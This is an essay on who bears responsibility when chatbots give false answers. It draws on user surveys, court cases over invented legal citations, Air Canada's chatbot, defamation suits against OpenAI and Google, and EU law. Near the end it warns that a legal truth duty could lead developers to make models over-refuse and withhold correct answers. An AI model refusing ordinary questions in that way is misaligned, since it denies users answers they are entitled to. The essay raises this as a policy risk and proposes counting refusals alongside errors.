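A person using a chatbot normally has more control than those pilots, because she isn't handling an emergency and can check an answer or leave it out. Elish's idea fits best when an employer requires staff to use a tool, sets a pace that leaves no time for checking and then disciplines whoever passes on a mistake. It fits much less well when a lawyer could look up the cases in a brief in a case-law database but doesn't.

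How much blame a worker deserves depends on whether they had a practical way to discover the error. That depends on their expertise, their time and their access to a reliable source. Signing a statement that they checked the answer doesn't give them any of these.

### Whom people hold responsible

*Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports who 220 ChatGPT users in the United Kingdom and the United States thought was responsible for the chatbot's deceptive answers. About 50% named its designers or creators, 21% named ChatGPT itself and 10% named users. Most of the remaining 18% or so presumably chose the company, which appears as a separate answer elsewhere in the results.

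The survey is weak evidence about who should pay when an answer causes harm. It included only people who had already received deceptive answers, and the word "deceptive" may have encouraged them to blame the makers. The most common complaint, from 54%, was that answers were too simple. Someone may reasonably blame designers for that without thinking the designers owe anyone compensation.

The researchers also interviewed 12 of these people. Eight held the engineers who built ChatGPT responsible, five the company that runs it, four the users and one ChatGPT itself, with some naming more than one party. One interviewee disagreed with blaming engineers, saying the company decides how the system works and engineers "don't have any control over it". Few of the technology workers in the focus groups could change a model either. None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences from a wrong answer.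 The reported answers don't include employers as a separate party.

A more recent poll, F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), gives ambiguous evidence in the other direction. It surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026, including 280 who didn't use chatbots. F-Secure sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in people's worries about technology. The poll reports that 89.5% of users considered it their own responsibility to check a chatbot's answers, but it describes this as "fully or mostly" their responsibility in one place and "full or partial" responsibility in another. A person who accepts part of the responsibility may still put most of it on the developer.

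Only 29.9% said they regularly checked, and the rest did so sometimes, rarely or never. If the same people answered both questions, at least about 60% accepted some responsibility for checking but didn't check regularly. When asked what stopped them, 37.5% said they had no reliable source to check against and 15.4% said they didn't know how, so blaming these people for carelessness would miss part of the problem.

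The two surveys covered different duties. A person can hold the maker responsible for a chatbot's errors and the user responsible for checking its answers, just as a driver should check the tyres but isn't responsible for a brake defect. F-Secure's report concludes that the people who build the tools are responsible, and that a system should have to show its uncertainty. That is the researcher's own judgement, and the poll didn't cover whether users agreed with it.

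### What developers promise and what they ask of users

Developers publish guidelines on how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) tells its models to be honest and to express uncertainty where it matters to the user. Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) calls for calibrated uncertainty. In these documents, both developers accept part of the duty to reduce errors and treat admitting doubt as part of a good answer.

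OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 warn that output may be inaccurate and require users to check it for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They also tell users not to treat output as their only source of truth. For users outside Europe, the terms cap OpenAI's liability to a person at $100 or the amount that person paid for the service in the previous year, whichever is greater. Businesses have separate contracts.

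A developer's model guidelines and its terms of use don't contradict each other, because a company can aim for accuracy and still admit that its product makes mistakes. But the guidelines generally give a user no right to compensation when the model falls short of them, whereas the terms are a contract that the user has accepted and is obliged to follow.

One of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees argued that people who agree to the terms "always need to double check any information". But many people accept terms without reading them, and an employee may have had no say in whether to accept them. The terms also can't bind outsiders, such as a customer who relies on what the employee passes on or a person falsely accused in a chatbot's answer.

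### Lawyers who file invented cases

The clearest examples of courts holding users responsible involve lawyers. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists court decisions about material invented by AI. One is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023 in which a lawyer had used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions as of December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. According to Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

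The total roughly tripled in less than ten months. More lawyers may be using AI, and opponents and judges now have more reason to look for false citations, so the increase doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless or that models invent cases more often. The database also can't include false citations that nobody noticed.

On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four cases that didn't exist. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that when a federal court asked for copies of the four cases, she sent 1,395 pages of other case law. At a hearing she offered three different cases, and she didn't admit to using AI until the judge asked. The federal court ordered her to pay $7,500 but declined to hold her client in contempt.

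The lawyer was suspended for more than the AI errors. She had also neglected clients, and a couple had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her. In the AI case, she had several chances to correct the brief but misled the court instead, and she is responsible for that no matter what produced the citations.

Another ruling considered whether a lawyer had the opportunity to check a filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers at fault over authorities invented by AI and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, accepted responsibility for the filing's errors but said he had received it at the last minute. The judge therefore didn't fine him, despite finding that he had broken the professional rules.

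Some courts now explicitly require people to check their citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a rule under which people must verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". Answers from specialist products still need checking. The library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they looked up documents before answering.

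Lawyers are unusually easy to hold responsible. Their professional duties to the court long predate chatbots, and they can usually find out in minutes whether a case exists. Judging whether the case supports the argument takes longer, but they are trained to do that too. An office worker who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar tax rule may have neither the training to judge the answer nor the source to check it against. Sanctioning a lawyer also doesn't settle whether the developer shares the blame, because the judge isn't deciding a claim against the developer.

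### Companies whose chatbots mislead customers

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

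Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the airline was responsible for all the information on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

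The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model, but the reasoning would be the same if an employee had typed the wrong policy onto the page. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent policies.

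*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes an argument by the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders that would make this a general rule. They say the law should treat an AI as an agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, so it shouldn't escape liability by using software instead.

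The agency argument works well for the customer in the opening example, who dealt with the company and had no say in what tools it used. Employers generally have to answer to outsiders for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, so the customer could still claim against the company even if it had told staff that the risk was theirs. That warning would matter mainly if the company decided to discipline the worker. The agency argument leaves open whether the company, after paying the customer, could recover any of the money from the developer.

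### When a chatbot makes a false accusation

Most rulings about developers have come in lawsuits brought by people or companies about whom an AI made false claims. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely reported that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

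Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, sets out the court's three grounds, each of which was enough to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as a statement of fact.
- Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He couldn't prove negligence, or the "actual malice" that American law requires from public figures, which means publishing something while knowing that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true.
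- He had no damages to recover.

The journalist was unusually well protected against being misled. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that he knew about hallucinations, had seen several disclaimers and was on the board of the foundation involved in the lawsuit. He also knew that his version of ChatGPT had a cutoff date before the lawsuit was filed. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Someone who knew none of this might well have believed the accusation.

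AEI (2025) defends the ruling as sound policy. It argues that the ruling rewards developers for warning users repeatedly and working to reduce errors, and that a newspaper that printed the false accusation would be easier to sue. This would place responsibility on whoever publicly repeats a chatbot's private answer. But adding a warning costs a developer much less than improving accuracy, and there is limited evidence that disclaimers help users. If courts give warnings too much weight, developers have less reason to reduce errors.

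Tedone points out that the court's reasoning may become harder to apply as chatbots improve. People who find a chatbot reliable are more likely to take its output as fact, despite the disclaimer. A more accurate model would make fewer false accusations, but its developer might find it harder to argue that nobody could reasonably have believed them.

In other cases, readers did believe the answer. The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025) describes how customers of Wolf River Electric cancelled their contracts after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a government lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. After failing to correct the false claims with Google's tools, Wolf River sued Google for defamation. Unlike Walters, it could point to readers who had acted on the false claims and to the business it had lost.

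In the United States, fault may still be hard to prove. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, which relies on what Calvert calls a "sensational" theory for proving actual malice. The article's subtitle suggests that the theory involves incriminating statements a chatbot allegedly made about its own developer. A court might reasonably be wary of such evidence, since a model that generates false claims about a person could also generate them about the company that built it.

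### The Munich ruling and its limits

The Munich court reached a different result from the court in Georgia, on different facts and under different law. Two publishers complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described fraudulent practices. It linked the publishers to unrelated firms, although none of its listed sources made that connection.

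German law treats an ordinary search engine as an indirect contributor to false statements on other people's websites. It normally has to act only after somebody reports an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich court held that AI Overviews don't qualify for this protection, because they are Google's own statements. LG München I gave several reasons:

- The overview evaluated and organised the material in its own words, and added claims that appeared in none of the sources.
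- Google could check an overview, at least by comparing it with the pages on which it was based.
- People need search engines to find their way around the internet, but they can manage without an AI summary.
- If Google weren't responsible, the publishers might have nobody to hold to account, since the owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that a person who makes a false statement usually remains liable even if readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read nothing else. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if users had to open all the links.

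An employer that buys a chatbot to save time can't also assume that staff will check every answer as thoroughly as if they had done the work themselves, because checking that thoroughly would take up most of the time saved.

The decision is a narrow interim order that forbids Google from repeating particular claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It doesn't award the publishers damages, and under German law this kind of order doesn't require proof of fault. The court also left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains. In this case, the publishers had complained on 2 February 2026, and a search eight days later still produced much the same text.

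Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on this view. A Frankfurt court accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a claim that a chatbot had made up. A higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. But The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that in June 2026 a Berlin court took the opposite view in a different context, treating AI Overviews as another form of search result, for which Google has only limited, indirect liability. Google has also appealed the Munich decision, so it is too early to say that German courts are converging.

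The courts in Georgia and Munich also gave different weight to warnings. The Georgia court relied partly on the disclaimers that Riehl had seen, while the Munich court found that nothing in the overview indicated it might be unreliable. A prominent warning would have removed that part of the Munich court's reasoning but might not have changed the outcome, because the court also held that readers' ability to check a statement doesn't excuse the party that made it.

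| Case | False answer | Who had to answer for it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio disciplinary case (2026) | Four invented court cases | The lawyer | She filed them and misled the court, among other misconduct |
| Delaware sanctions | Invented legal authorities | Two of three lawyers | The third had received the filing late |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | A discount rule that didn't exist | The airline | It was responsible for everything on its website |
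| *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) | An accusation of embezzlement | Nobody | The reader had reason to doubt it, and Walters proved neither fault nor damages |
| Munich publishers (2026) | Links to fraud schemes | Google, which has appealed | The overview was Google's own statement |

None of these rulings decides whether an employer that compensates a misled customer can recover the money from the AI's developer. Walters and the publishers sued over damage to their reputations, not over money they lost by relying on the AI. A business that lost money that way would probably have to sue the developer under its contract, whose terms may limit what it can recover.

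### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with the duties to reduce and disclose errors. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The provider, usually the developer, must design the system to be appropriately accurate and state its level of accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

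This division of the work is sensible, though a provider can't remove automation bias just by telling people it exists. The rules also leave out many everyday uses. A general chatbot that answers questions about refunds, for example, would not normally count as high-risk. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the general-purpose models behind such chatbots to give companies that build on them documentation of the models' capabilities and limitations. A worker who uses the finished product has no similar right to see this documentation.

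The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for areas such as hiring and credit were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The Act also does little for someone already harmed. The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) observed that the Act offers such a person only a complaint to the regulator, in addition to any claims under other laws.

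The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In some technically complex cases, a court can presume the defect, the causal link, or both.

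The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A patient injured by a defective medical AI might therefore have a claim against its manufacturer under the directive, but the customer who spent money because of a false refund policy would have to rely on national law, as would a company that lost a contract because of a chatbot's error.

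Even a claim for physical injury could raise a difficult question because, according to the directive's introductory text, information such as the content of e-books and media files is not a product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, its maker might argue that the answer is only information, like a misprint in a medical e-book. The patient could reply that the software is defective because it produces dangerous answers. The patient's argument seems more convincing for a product sold to give medical advice than for a general chatbot, but courts will have to decide.

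### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue that existing law misses the harm caused by "careless speech", their term for output that sounds helpful and confident but contains mistakes, misleading references or biased information. A single mistake may be too small for anyone to sue over, but many could still damage science, education and public knowledge, because people repeat them and may later find them in sources they trust.

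The three researchers found that duties to tell the truth in European law are limited and mostly apply to particular sectors, professions or state bodies. They propose a legal duty for developers to build models that tell the truth, whether the models are specialised or general-purpose. Open and democratic processes would help decide what this requires. The duty would apply even if no user suffered a loss, so it could cover errors that defamation and product liability law do not.

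One objection is that somebody would have to decide what is true. That is easy for the date of a treaty, but much harder for a disputed question in medicine or politics, where a regulator's answer could be wrong or suppress reasonable disagreement. A public process might make the decision more legitimate, but not necessarily more accurate.

The duty could also encourage developers to make their models refuse too many questions. If regulators counted only false statements, developers could comply by making models that withhold many correct answers along with the wrong ones.

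A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The law could require developers to test their models on questions with well-established answers, publish the error rates by subject and show that the confidence their products express matches those rates. Regulators could check this without ruling on disputed questions. They could also count refusals alongside mistakes, so that a developer gained nothing by making its model answer less. In the refund example, such a law would give the employer better evidence for deciding whether to use the chatbot. The employer would still have to test the chatbot on the company's refund policy, and the customer would need some other law to get the money back.
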